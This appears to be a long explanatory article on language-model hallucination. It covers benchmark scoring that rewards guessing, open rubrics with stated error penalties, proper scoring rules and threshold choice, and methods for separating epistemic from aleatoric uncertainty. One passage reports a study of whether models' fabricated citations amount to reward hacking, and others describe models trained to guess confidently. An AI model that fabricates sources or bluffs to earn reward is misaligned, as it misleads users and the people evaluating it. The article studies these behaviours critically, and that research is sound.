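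Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40%, as expected from the δ term. The published article lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, initials and employers that match Kalai's and Vempala's, so the test was not entirely independent of the theory.

Fabricated references are an awkward case for the theorem. Web pages, CVs and other articles mention books and articles repeatedly, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem gives only a minimum error rate, and that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does.

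### What happens after pretraining

The inequality holds for any model, including a finished chatbot. But it is informative only when δ is small, and post-training need not keep it small. Kalai and colleagues write in the preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, they describe a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They also reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and that the model was less so after reinforcement learning. In a talk on this work published in December 2025, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

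Press coverage often missed this limit. For example, Xing wrote in *Why OpenAI’s solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT* that the paper shows that hallucinations are "mathematically inevitable".

The *Nature* article says that a well-trained chatbot should be poorly calibrated, but this refers only to δ. A chatbot that says "I don't know" about every birthday it never saw has moved a lot of probability away from where its training text put it. The confidence figures it states when it does answer could still be accurate.

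The theorem explains why developers start with a model that guesses, but not why chatbots still guess after developers have worked to stop them. Kalai and colleagues use grading to explain why the guessing persists.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Accuracy is the scoring rule with an error penalty L of 0, which makes the threshold t zero as well. Any chance of being right, even 1 in 365, is then worth taking. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes. If one of a finite list of plausible answers must be right, at least one of them has a better than zero chance of earning credit, and abstaining has none. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that even a random guess beats abstaining on multiple-choice tests, but on open questions a model needs some inkling of the answer to gain from guessing. Even without one, a guess scores no worse than abstaining.

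Results from two OpenAI models show how much grading by accuracy can hide. Kalai and colleagues tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without stating a scoring rule and then with an instruction to always make a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
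| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With no rule stated, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it makes almost four times as many errors. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the first case came from abstaining, not from knowing less.

The table also suggests that GPT-5-mini chose its abstentions well. When free to abstain, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. Forcing it to guess added about 62 answers per 100 questions, but only about 6 more right ones, a success rate of roughly 9%. (This is approximate, because some of its other answers may also have changed between the two runs.)

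Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. Nine mark each item right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, an admission of ignorance may earn only a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a "fair" reply containing hallucinations can earn a 5 or 6.

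The sample of ten is small, and the authors chose it for influence as of June 2025. They included the Open LLM Leaderboard, which stopped updating in 2025, because researchers had cited it widely. They acknowledge that HELM, the large collection of tests behind another of the leaderboards, includes some on which "I don't know" is the correct answer, but its main leaderboard leaves those tests out. This supports their point that specialised hallucination tests don't help much while the headline scores reward guessing.

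### Putting the penalty in the question

Penalising wrong answers is an old remedy, to which Kalai and colleagues make two additions. The first is an open rubric, meaning that the question includes the rules for scoring errors and abstentions. The second is to apply such rubrics to the popular benchmarks that developers compete on, instead of building another hallucination test.

They have a practical reason for stating the penalty. The right penalty depends on the setting, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for an elevator. If a benchmark keeps its penalty secret, a model can only guess how cautious to be, and developers can fairly complain that the choice was arbitrary. When the question states the penalty, even an arbitrary one is fair, and one model can in principle be best at every threshold. The preprint calls this ability to answer or abstain as the threshold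 requires behavioural calibration. (It also gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, a slip for 3.)

The case study tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026 to find out which kind of grading would encourage a developer to adopt a simple fix for hallucination. With this fix, a model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it returns the first answer; otherwise, it says "I don't know".

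Each cell in the table below gives the score without the fix, then with it. Net score is right answers minus wrong ones, as a share of all questions.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
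| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The fix lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy, so a developer trying to maximise accuracy would leave it out. When the question states the scoring rule, the fix raises every model's accuracy and net score. However, the small accuracy gains come from having a second attempt, because when the rubric tells a model never to abstain, a different procedure replaces the fix and the model picks the better of its two answers. The net scores are better evidence, and the fix raises them whether or not the question states the penalty. Stating the penalty also changes models' behaviour without any retraining. Grok 4's net score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 just from being told the rule.

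As the threshold rose from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, models abstained more at each step, with one exception, but still far too little. At 0.75 and 0.9, where a wrong answer loses 3 and 9 points, all four models without the fix had negative scores, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A negative score at 0.75 means that a model was right on fewer than three quarters of the questions it answered. Moon also found negative scores at 0.75 in smaller open models, whose abstentions barely changed with the stated threshold.

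### Would new scores change training?

Everything so far shows which behaviour earns the best score, but not whether benchmark scores caused chatbots to guess. The *Nature* article has no experiment on that question. The article says that developers in effect optimise these scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, but choosing among finished models by their scores is different from rewarding guesses during training, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* treats such selection as a separate level of the problem. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on SimpleQA.

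Experiments show that rewards during training affect how often a model abstains. In reinforcement learning, a model tries each question several times, and training strengthens the replies that earn the most reward. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on school mathematics this way, with one fixed reward for "I don't know" and another for a right answer. At the start, 70% of the model's answers were right. They predicted that it would go on answering if 70% of the reward for a right answer was more than the reward for abstaining. No run that met this condition collapsed into abstaining. At one reward ratio that didn't meet it, every run collapsed, with the model answering at most a fifth of the problems.

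This supports the idea that rewarding abstention changes behaviour, but it also shows how the change can go wrong. An open rubric with a 75% threshold gives 0.75 points for abstaining. This model would fall slightly below that threshold, so if the rubric were used as a training reward, the model might learn to abstain on nearly everything, including problems it can solve.

Training can also have the opposite effect. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tracked false answers that reinforcement learning had strengthened. It found that models retained these answers as training continued and became less likely to choose "None of the above".

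The most direct test of the incentive account gave a mixed result. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a preregistered study, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve openly available models at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for sources also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models. Naboulsi predicted that if training had taught models to fake citations for reward, the rise would be largest where the incentive to fake them was strongest, but it wasn't. Models that had only learned to follow instructions might produce the same figures. Naboulsi concludes that proof would need an experiment that changes the reward during training.

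Human raters' preferences are probably another source of pressure to guess, and changing how benchmarks are scored would not remove it. Many developers train chatbots on human ratings of their replies, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

### Objections to the diagnosis

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. A transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, must always produce another token. In their view, it has no way to withhold an answer and no representation of what it knows, so "I don't know" is just a string of words it has learned to produce in certain contexts. Incentives, they argue, could change how often that string appears but could not make it depend on whether the model knows the answer. They propose an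 external program that checks each claim against a database and blocks those it can't confirm. They report that it abstained with perfect precision.

The two sides agree on more than the title suggests, since Kalai and colleagues also think that base models will hallucinate. They disagree about whether a model has any usable signal of its own ignorance. GPT-5-mini's results are hard to explain without one, because it was right about 43% of the time when it chose to answer and about 9% of the time when forced to. "I don't know" may be a learned string of words, but this model produced it mostly when it didn't know the answer. The success of an outside checker shows that outside checking works, but it doesn't show that nothing else can. In its own summary of the work of Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI replies more simply that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

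Other critics agree that grading by accuracy rewards guessing but doubt that penalizing errors will solve the problem. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses an old riddle in which a boy's father has just died and a surgeon cannot operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is his mother. If someone changes the story so that the mother dies, the surgeon is obviously the father, but models that know the original have given elaborate wrong answers. A penalty for errors does little good when a model cannot detect that it might be wrong. The commentary also questions why competing companies would adopt a score that draws attention to their products' flaws.

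Xing thinks customers are the obstacle, because they want confident answers and checking for certainty takes more computing. The fix in the case study, for example, needs two answers and a comparison instead of a single answer. But an open rubric doesn't require a model to be cautious. With the threshold at zero, the model should give its best guess, so the same model could serve people who want one.

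The harder problem is that people using a chatbot rarely state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. A model could therefore do well on every open rubric by adjusting its caution as instructed, and still guess freely when someone asks a question without stating a threshold.

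## How the choice of score changes which model looks best

This example uses three new models, again called A, B and C, which each get the same 100 factual questions. Model A always answers, and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on the other 35 by replying "I don't know". Model C gets 20 right and 1 wrong, and abstains on 79. The last column shows a program that always abstains, and bold marks the best result in each row.

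| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 60 / 40 / 0 | 50 / 15 / 35 | 20 / 1 / 79 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Accuracy | **60%** | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Net score (L = 1) | 20 | **35** | 19 | 0 |
| Score with L = 3 | −60 | 5 | **17** | 0 |
| F-score | 60% | **61%** | 33% | undefined |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 30% | 1.25% | **0%** |

A and B tie at a penalty of 0.4, which corresponds to a threshold of 29%, and both score 44 there. A has 10 more right answers than B and 25 more wrong ones, so 29% of its 35 extra answers are right, and they improve the score only when the threshold is below 29%. B and C tie at a penalty of about 2.14, which corresponds to a threshold of 68%, and both score about 18 there. B gives 44 more answers than C, and 68% of them are right, so they improve the score only when the threshold is below 68%. Above a threshold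 of about 95%, even C's answers aren't reliable enough, and answering nothing scores best.

Terven and colleagues express the score at a given threshold as coverage multiplied by the amount by which the model's accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds the threshold. At a 75% threshold, B answers 65 questions and its accuracy exceeds the threshold by about 2 points. C answers only 21 questions but exceeds it by about 20 points, so C scores higher. C's lead is fragile because each error at this penalty cancels three right answers. If C had answered four more questions and got them all wrong, it would have tied with B.

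The hallucination rate in the last row follows the definition in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not correct, so it measures how often a model says something false when it fails to give the right answer. C's rate is 1 in 80, but the program that never answers scores better, with a rate of zero. A model that always answers gets 100% even if 99 of its answers are right and one is wrong. (Partly correct answers, which the benchmark counts separately, would lower the figure.) The rate therefore needs to be read alongside the accuracy and combined index that Jackson and colleagues also publish.

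The F-score comes from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which also introduced SimpleQA, the source of the KVOS-TV question. It is the harmonic mean of two percentages: right answers among all questions, and right answers among the questions attempted. For a model with R right answers in K attempts at N questions, the F-score is 2R/(N + K). Answering one more question therefore raises the score, on average, if the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. To raise its score, B should guess whenever that chance is above about 30%, while a model with an F-score of 10% should guess whenever it is above 5%. Weaker models therefore gain more from guessing. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score encourages some guessing, and offer a single-number alternative that avoids this by applying a fixed penalty for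 errors.

### Two proper scores with different winners

Proper scoring rules can also rank the same models differently. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 questions right, but one states 70% confidence every time and the other states 99.9%. The last row shows the scores for a model that gives the same answers with 90% confidence, which matches its accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Log score |
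|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.130 | 0.441 |
| 99.9% | 0.100 | 0.692 |
| 90% (honest) | 0.090 | 0.325 |

Both rules are proper, so the honest report scores best under each. The overconfident model ranks above the underconfident one under the Brier score but below it under the log score.

The disagreement comes from the imaginary users whose thresholds lie between 70% and 99.9%, because users below that range accept both models' answers and users above it reject both. Users with thresholds between 70% and 90% should accept answers that are right 90% of the time, but they reject the underconfident model's answers because its stated confidence is too low. Those with thresholds between 90% and 99.9% should reject such answers, but they accept the overconfident model's because its stated confidence is too high.

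| Users' thresholds | Better served by | Brier advantage | Log advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 90% | the model that states 99.9% | 0.040 | 0.116 |
| 90% to 99.9% | the model that states 70% | 0.010 | 0.367 |

The harm to the demanding users is comparatively small under the Brier score, but it outweighs everything else under the log score, which gives heavy weight to thresholds near 100%. If the second model had been less overconfident and stated 98%, it would have won under both rules.

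*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* re-examines a comparison of real solar flare forecasts in which the ranking also depended on the score. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But the Korean agency's log score was infinite because one of its forecasts was certain and wrong, while Trinity's was 0.587. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to such infinite penalties in 1998, complaining that they make it "an unforgivable sin" to call an extremely improbable event impossible.

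Selten thought that judgment unacceptable, but someone estimating the risk of a rare disaster might find it sensible. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes choosing a scoring rule as a value judgment about how much probabilities differ from one another. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends matching the score to the task, and suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) found no clear criterion for preferring one proper rule to another.

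So a score always favours some users over others, and people who evaluate language models disagree about who should make that choice.

### One penalty for everyone

The case for a fixed penalty is that it stops people from choosing the score after seeing the results. Without one, the developers of A, B and C could each truthfully claim to have the best model. Wei and colleagues argue that a single number can be very useful even when it is imperfect. Buyers have to choose a model, and a number that means the same thing for every model and from year to year makes that easier.

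AA-Omniscience sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. Its index is the net score on a scale from −100 to 100, so a positive figure means that the model gave more right answers than wrong ones. A partly correct answer, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8, neither gains nor loses points. All the models receive the same instruction, which tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

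One way to make models' scores comparable is to remove abstention. For its *SimpleQA Verified* results, Epoch AI tells each model that the questions are "a guessing game, not a test" and that errors carry no penalty. This sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero for every model, so caution doesn't make a model look ignorant. The scores then fairly compare how much models know, but they can't show whether models recognise what they don't know.

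Any fixed penalty suits some uses badly. Wei and colleagues call the choice of penalty "somewhat arbitrary", and Kalai and colleagues say that the 50% threshold behind the net score is not right for every use, though arguably better than the zero threshold of plain accuracy. A leaderboard with a penalty of 1 ranks B first, but someone collecting leads to check might prefer A, and a pharmacist would surely prefer C.

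Jackson and colleagues also admit that a model that abstained from every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested, but they say this case is rare in practice, since even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. The ranking makes sense for a user with a 50% threshold. Only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so for that user silence is at least as good as the other 33. But many users have lower thresholds, and for them ranking a silent model fourth is useless advice.

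### A threshold for each use

According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any positive penalty for wrong answers fits that ranking, so A, B or C could score best depending on the penalty chosen. The right penalty varies with the setting, so Kalai and colleagues want each question to state it.

In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each question its own penalty, because a mistake in a practice algebra problem does little harm, while a wrong medication dose may cause an overdose. They show language models four questions at a time and ask which would have the worst consequences if a model failed it, and which the mildest. A statistical model converts many of these choices into a continuous scale, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results, and the scale sets the penalty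 for each of 15,000 questions. Some of the 20 systems they tested had almost the same accuracy but differed considerably in utility.

Lei and colleagues also charge for unnecessary abstention, since a user who gets no answer has to look elsewhere. If a wrong answer costs *L* and declining an answerable question costs *R*, answering pays when

p ≥ (L − R)/(1 + L).

They set *R* at 2 in their main tests. With an error penalty of 3, the threshold then falls from 75% to 25%. If all 100 questions have answers, these penalties give A a score of −60, B −65 and C −141. C, which had the best score at L = 3, now comes last by a wide margin. A user who asks for caution because errors are harmful may therefore want the opposite policy if going without an answer is harmful too, as it is for an emergency doctor who needs to know a dose within the minute.

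Comparisons between questions can show that a dosing error is worse than an algebra error, but whether it should cancel out 9 right answers or 5 depends on how the researchers convert the scale into points. Lei and colleagues compared some of the machine judgments with those of human annotators, which tests the ordering more than the point values. The harm from a dosing error also depends on whether the person asking is a nurse at a bedside or a student revising for an exam, and few people say which they are.

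Stating the threshold also helps only if models act on it, and the smaller open models that Moon tested barely did. When the prompt limited them to an answer or "I abstain", raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them abstain more often, but their abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. A developer could probably train models to do better, but until then users of such models can infer very little from a stated threshold about what responses to expect.

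### A probability that leaves the choice to the user

Weather forecasters avoid the problem of setting a threshold by publishing a probability. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, by researchers at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, gives the example of a city that will cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. A farmer or an airline may act at a different probability, but all of them can use the same forecast. Similarly, if a model answers "KVOS-TV, 30%", a researcher can follow it up as a lead, and an editor has a reason to leave the station out.

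Adjusting probabilities to fit a threshold can make forecasts worse for some users. The bureau's thunderstorm outlook changes from "possible" to "likely" at about 30%, and meteorologists regularly lowered their probabilities to just under 30% to keep them consistent with the outlook. This made the forecasts better for people who act at 30% or a little above, but for people who act at between 22% and 29%, the official forecasts were worse than the automated ones the meteorologists had started from.

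Reporting a probability leaves the decision to the user, but anyone comparing two models still has to decide how much weight to give each kind of user. That weighting separated the 70% model from the 99.9% model. You can postpone choosing the weights by plotting each model's average loss at every threshold. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) named this chart a Murphy diagram. If one model's curve is never above the other's, that model is at least as good under every proper score. If the curves cross, some proper scores rank one model higher and others rank the other higher. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which applies the method to financial risk, points out that any single score imposes an order on forecasts that is usually hard to justify, but that the full curves may not produce a winner, which is unhelpful to someone who has to choose.

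The approach also needs probabilities that are well calibrated on unfamiliar questions. Without them, it can do worse than letting the model decide whether to answer. Moon tested this with a program that released a model's answer only if its P(True), adjusted to match how often the model's answers had proved right, met the threshold. Raising the threshold could therefore never increase coverage. At a threshold of 50%, the program clearly beat the models' own choices between answering and "I abstain", at least when Moon made the adjustment using the test questions themselves. But when Moon based the adjustment on one collection of trivia questions and tested the program on another, it did worse than the models' own choices at a threshold of 75%.

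Most people asking a chatbot a question have also never worked out a confidence threshold. A probability suits software that can apply a rule thousands of times, or a professional who knows how serious an error would be. For everyone else, someone will have to choose a default threshold, which reopens the dispute about who sets it.

### Publishing utility, a proper score and the abstention rate

In September 2026, Srijith Ravikumar proposed in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that benchmarks publish three measures together. The first is utility, the score for right answers, errors and abstentions, calculated at a range of thresholds. The second is a strictly proper score for the confidence a model states in the answers it gives, and the third is the abstention rate for each type of question.

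Reporting scores across a range of thresholds would show most of how the choice of score affects the ranking. It requires no new answers, since a grader can take the counts for A, B and C and recalculate the totals for any penalty. Readers would see that A is best for thresholds up to 29%, B from 29% to 68%, and C from 68% to 95%, and could look up the best model for their own threshold. Ravikumar points out that this covers every possible set of points, provided that a right answer scores more than an abstention and an abstention scores no less than an error. This includes scores that penalise abstaining. For example, an error penalty of 3 and an abstention penalty of 2 give the same ranking as a threshold of 25%. A single range of thresholds doesn't cover UtilityBench, however, where the penalty varies from question to question. It also shows only what the models did under one prompt, and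 not whether they would become more cautious if told that errors were heavily penalised.

The proper score cannot rank models on its own, because each model chooses which questions it is graded on. Suppose A, B and C honestly report their average accuracy (60%, 77% and 95%) as their confidence in every answer. Their Brier scores on the questions they answered are then 0.24, 0.18 and 0.05. C looks far better, perhaps largely because it skipped every difficult question. A model that answered one easy question correctly and claimed certainty would get a perfect score, and a model that never answered would have no score.

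Human forecasters can exploit the same weakness. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes that people who pick their own questions can lower their Brier scores by picking easy ones, and corrects for this by comparing each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. This correction doesn't work for abstentions, because they include no forecast to compare.

Grading only the answered questions also undermines the incentive that makes a proper score useful. A model that is 60% sure does best to say 60% if it answers, but that answer has an expected loss of 0.24, which would worsen an average loss that might otherwise be 0.05. The model can protect its average by abstaining, even when the user would gladly have accepted a 60% chance of a correct answer. Ravikumar therefore uses the proper score only to check whether a model's confidence is accurate enough for its choices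 about abstaining to make sense. Ravikumar warns that even this check allows strict comparisons only between models that answer the same share of questions, and recommends that new benchmarks collect a confidence figure for every item.

Three published measures still don't determine which model a leaderboard should rank first. Ravikumar accepts that people will want a ranking and would base it on utility at a chosen threshold, so whoever runs the leaderboard must choose the threshold. That choice can easily change the ranking. When Ravikumar rescored eight models from 2024 using their published SimpleQA results, the model that led at a threshold of 50% fell to fifth at 67%, and a program that always abstained would have beaten all eight at both thresholds.

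Errors in the answer key limit how high the confidence threshold can usefully be set. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have flaws, such as ambiguous wording or a second correct answer. If a model knew every fact and the grader wrongly marked 3 of its 100 answers as errors, it would score 97 − 27 = 70 at a threshold of 90%, where each error subtracts 9 points. At 99%, where each error subtracts 99 points, it would score −200 and rank below a program that answered "I don't know" to every question.

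## Kinds of ignorance that a score cannot draw out

Suppose you have tossed one coin many thousands of times and know that it is fair, but you know nothing about a second coin, which might land heads always, never, or at any rate in between. If someone asks for the probability of heads on the next toss, the right answer is 50% for both coins. The expected Brier score is 0.25 in each case, so a grader who sees one probability and one toss cannot tell which coin you know to be fair.

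Your uncertainty about the fair coin is *aleatoric*, which means it comes from chance and remains however much you learn. With the second coin you also have *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and shrinks as you gather evidence. If the second coin landed heads 90 times in 100 tosses, you would raise your forecast of heads to about 89%.

A language model may give a word a low probability because it doesn't know a fact or because other words would fit equally well. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that gives "Finland" a probability of 5% when it writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland, and gives "lakes" 5% when it writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes". The first low probability is a warning of a factual error, since Vänern is in Sweden. The second is low only because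 "landscapes" or "cities" would have fit equally well.

This problem arises when the outcome involves chance or when many different replies would be right. By contrast, "Which station first showed the series?" has one fixed answer, so if a model gives KVOS-TV a 30% chance, that number reflects only its ignorance, and an ordinary proper score can grade it.

### Reporting a distribution over probabilities

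One remedy is to ask for a second-order distribution, which spreads weight over the possible probabilities, instead of a single probability. For a coin, the distribution covers its possible long-run shares of heads. You would put all the weight on 50% for the fair coin and spread it evenly from 0% to 100% for the unknown one. Several machine-learning methods train networks to produce such distributions. These methods need a loss that makes the honest distribution the best one to report, but Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that no reasonable loss does this.

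They assume that the learner reports a distribution *Q*, sees one outcome, and pays a loss that depends only on the report and the outcome. Nobody ever observes the bias itself. If the learner's own belief about the bias averages *m*, its expected loss is

m × L(Q, heads) + (1 − m) × L(Q, tails).

The expected loss of a report depends on the learner's belief only through its average. That average is 50% for both the fair coin and the unknown one, so any given report has the same expected loss for either coin. If "certainly fair" were the single best report for the fair coin, it would also be the single best report for the unknown coin, even though the learner isn't certain that coin is fair. So no loss of this kind can be strictly proper.

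A loss can still be proper in the weaker sense. If a grader applies the Brier score to the average of the reported distribution, an honest report scores as well as any other, but so does every distribution with the same average. Bengs and colleagues state a theorem that no loss in two broad classes has even this weaker property. That is too strong, because the Brier score of the average meets their conditions for the first class and is proper. The result about strict propriety still holds, since it needs only the formula above.

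Earlier, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined the losses that researchers were using. One type draws a bias at random from the reported distribution and applies an ordinary loss to it. With the Brier score, this adds the variance of the distribution to the expected loss. A uniform distribution has a variance of 1/12, so honestly reporting that the coin's bias is unknown gives an expected loss of 0.33, while falsely claiming to know that the coin is fair gives 0.25. A learner trained this way on a single toss that landed heads would report complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

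The other type adds a penalty for departing from an even spread, and the weight of that penalty largely determines how much doubt the learner reports. Bengs and colleagues require only that doubt fall as tosses accumulate and vanish in the limit. They prove that too light a penalty violates the first requirement and too heavy a penalty violates the second, although their proofs don't rule out a workable range in between. They also simulated a fair coin, with the results below on a scale from 0 (certainty about the bias) to 9.97 (complete ignorance).

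| Penalty weight | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

After ten tosses, the learner reports either certainty or almost total ignorance, depending on a setting that the researcher chose. Reducing the penalty as data accumulate would help, but the researcher would still control how much doubt the learner reports. Bengs and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning needs a prior, a starting belief that someone has to supply and that affects how much doubt remains.

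### Two answers to the same question

The impossibility argument allows only one outcome per report. Two tosses of the same coin give the grader more to work with. The fair coin lands heads twice with probability 1/4. For the unknown coin, the probability is the average of the squared bias *b* over an even spread:

∫ from 0 to 1 of b² db = 1/3.

| | Two heads | One of each | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
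| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Unknown coin | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An ordinary log score on the pair now rewards an honest report of ignorance. Someone with the unknown coin expects a loss of 1.10 if they report the second row and 1.16 if they pretend to know the coin is fair.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict both, letting it see the first while it predicts the second. They compare this to a student copying from a neighbour, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the material. Once you have seen the unknown coin land heads, the probability of a second head rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while for the fair coin it stays at 1/2. The size of the change gives the variance of the belief about the bias:

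P(heads) × [P(heads after seeing heads) − P(heads)] = 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12.

The same formula gives zero for the fair coin. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the formula correctly measures how much the true probabilities vary among questions that the model cannot tell apart. Training with the log score encourages calibration on pairs but doesn't guarantee it.

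Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small images, each labelled by more than 50 people, where the task was to predict how the labels would divide among the classes. The best pair-trained model's estimates of its own error were off by 0.009, compared with 0.039 for the best alternative, a group of eight separately trained networks. They then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each image. The group's actual error nearly tripled, but the error estimated from disagreements among its networks did not change.

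Another experiment used a small language model trained on true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Each digit has many true descriptions, so the model gives any one of them a low probability even when it knows the digit. Johnson and colleagues therefore divide a statement's probability by the probability the model gives it after seeing the same statement as a first answer.

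Suppose a quarter of the answers in the training data name the digit outright. A model with no idea which digit is correct gives "That is 7" a probability of 2.5%, which rises to 25% once it has seen that answer, so the ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.1. A model that knows the digit is 7 gives that answer 25% both times, for a ratio of 1. In theory, the share of false statements is at most 1 minus the ratio, and this mostly held. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and on some malformed text it reached about 10,000.

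Pairs are only a partial solution, because they reveal the average and variance of a belief but not its full shape. A coin that is equally likely to have a bias of 21% or 79% gives the same pair probabilities as the unknown coin. Three tosses cannot distinguish them either, and with four, the chance of all heads is 19.4% for this coin and 20% for the unknown one. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to any number of answers and shows that more answers reveal more of the belief's shape. But the method needs several independent answers to the same question. Several doctors can independently judge whether an X-ray shows a bone that needs a cast, but a patient's health outcome happens only once.

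The second answer must also come from the source that the model is learning to predict, because sampling the model twice only produces two of its own guesses. A related test, from the paper with the Vänern example, works to some extent without paired training. The researchers put a model's proposed completion before the prompt, as if it came from an earlier document, and ask for the completion again. If the model is ignorant of a fixed fact, it should copy the suggestion, and if many words would fit, it should copy less. With LLaMA models, the test identified words on which a larger model was sure and the smaller one was not, with an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for a measure based only on the original probabilities. It failed with Pythia models, which tended to repeat the suggestion regardless.

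### Doubt placed on "I don't know"

Other researchers still use questions with one correct answer but grade more of what the model reports. In *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, Burns (2025) adds "I don't know" to the options in a multiple-choice question and scores the probabilities a model gives to all of them. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 40%. The first puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", while the second puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know". Both get the same accuracy score, although the second puts much less probability on wrong answers.

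Burns's Distributional Correctness Score, with its default settings, is

(c − w)(1 − d),

where *c* is the probability on the right answer, *w* the total on wrong answers and *d* the probability on "I don't know". The first model scores −0.19 and the second +0.12. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, the formula simplifies to c² − w². Moving probability from wrong answers to "I don't know" therefore always raises the score, while moving it from one wrong answer to another changes nothing.

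The score is not proper, and Burns did not intend it to be. Suppose a model believes that A has a 60% chance of being right and B has 40%. Reporting those figures scores 0.04 on average, while claiming certainty in A scores 0.20. When no option has more than a 50% chance, the best report puts everything on "I don't know". A model that maximised this score would either claim certainty or abstain, with the same 50% threshold as the net score, so its report would no longer show how unsure it was.

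A model can be unsure of a definite fact, and the Brier score rewards it for reporting how unsure it is. This is true even if, as Burns argues, it makes no sense to ask how often each option is correct because factual questions have definite answers.

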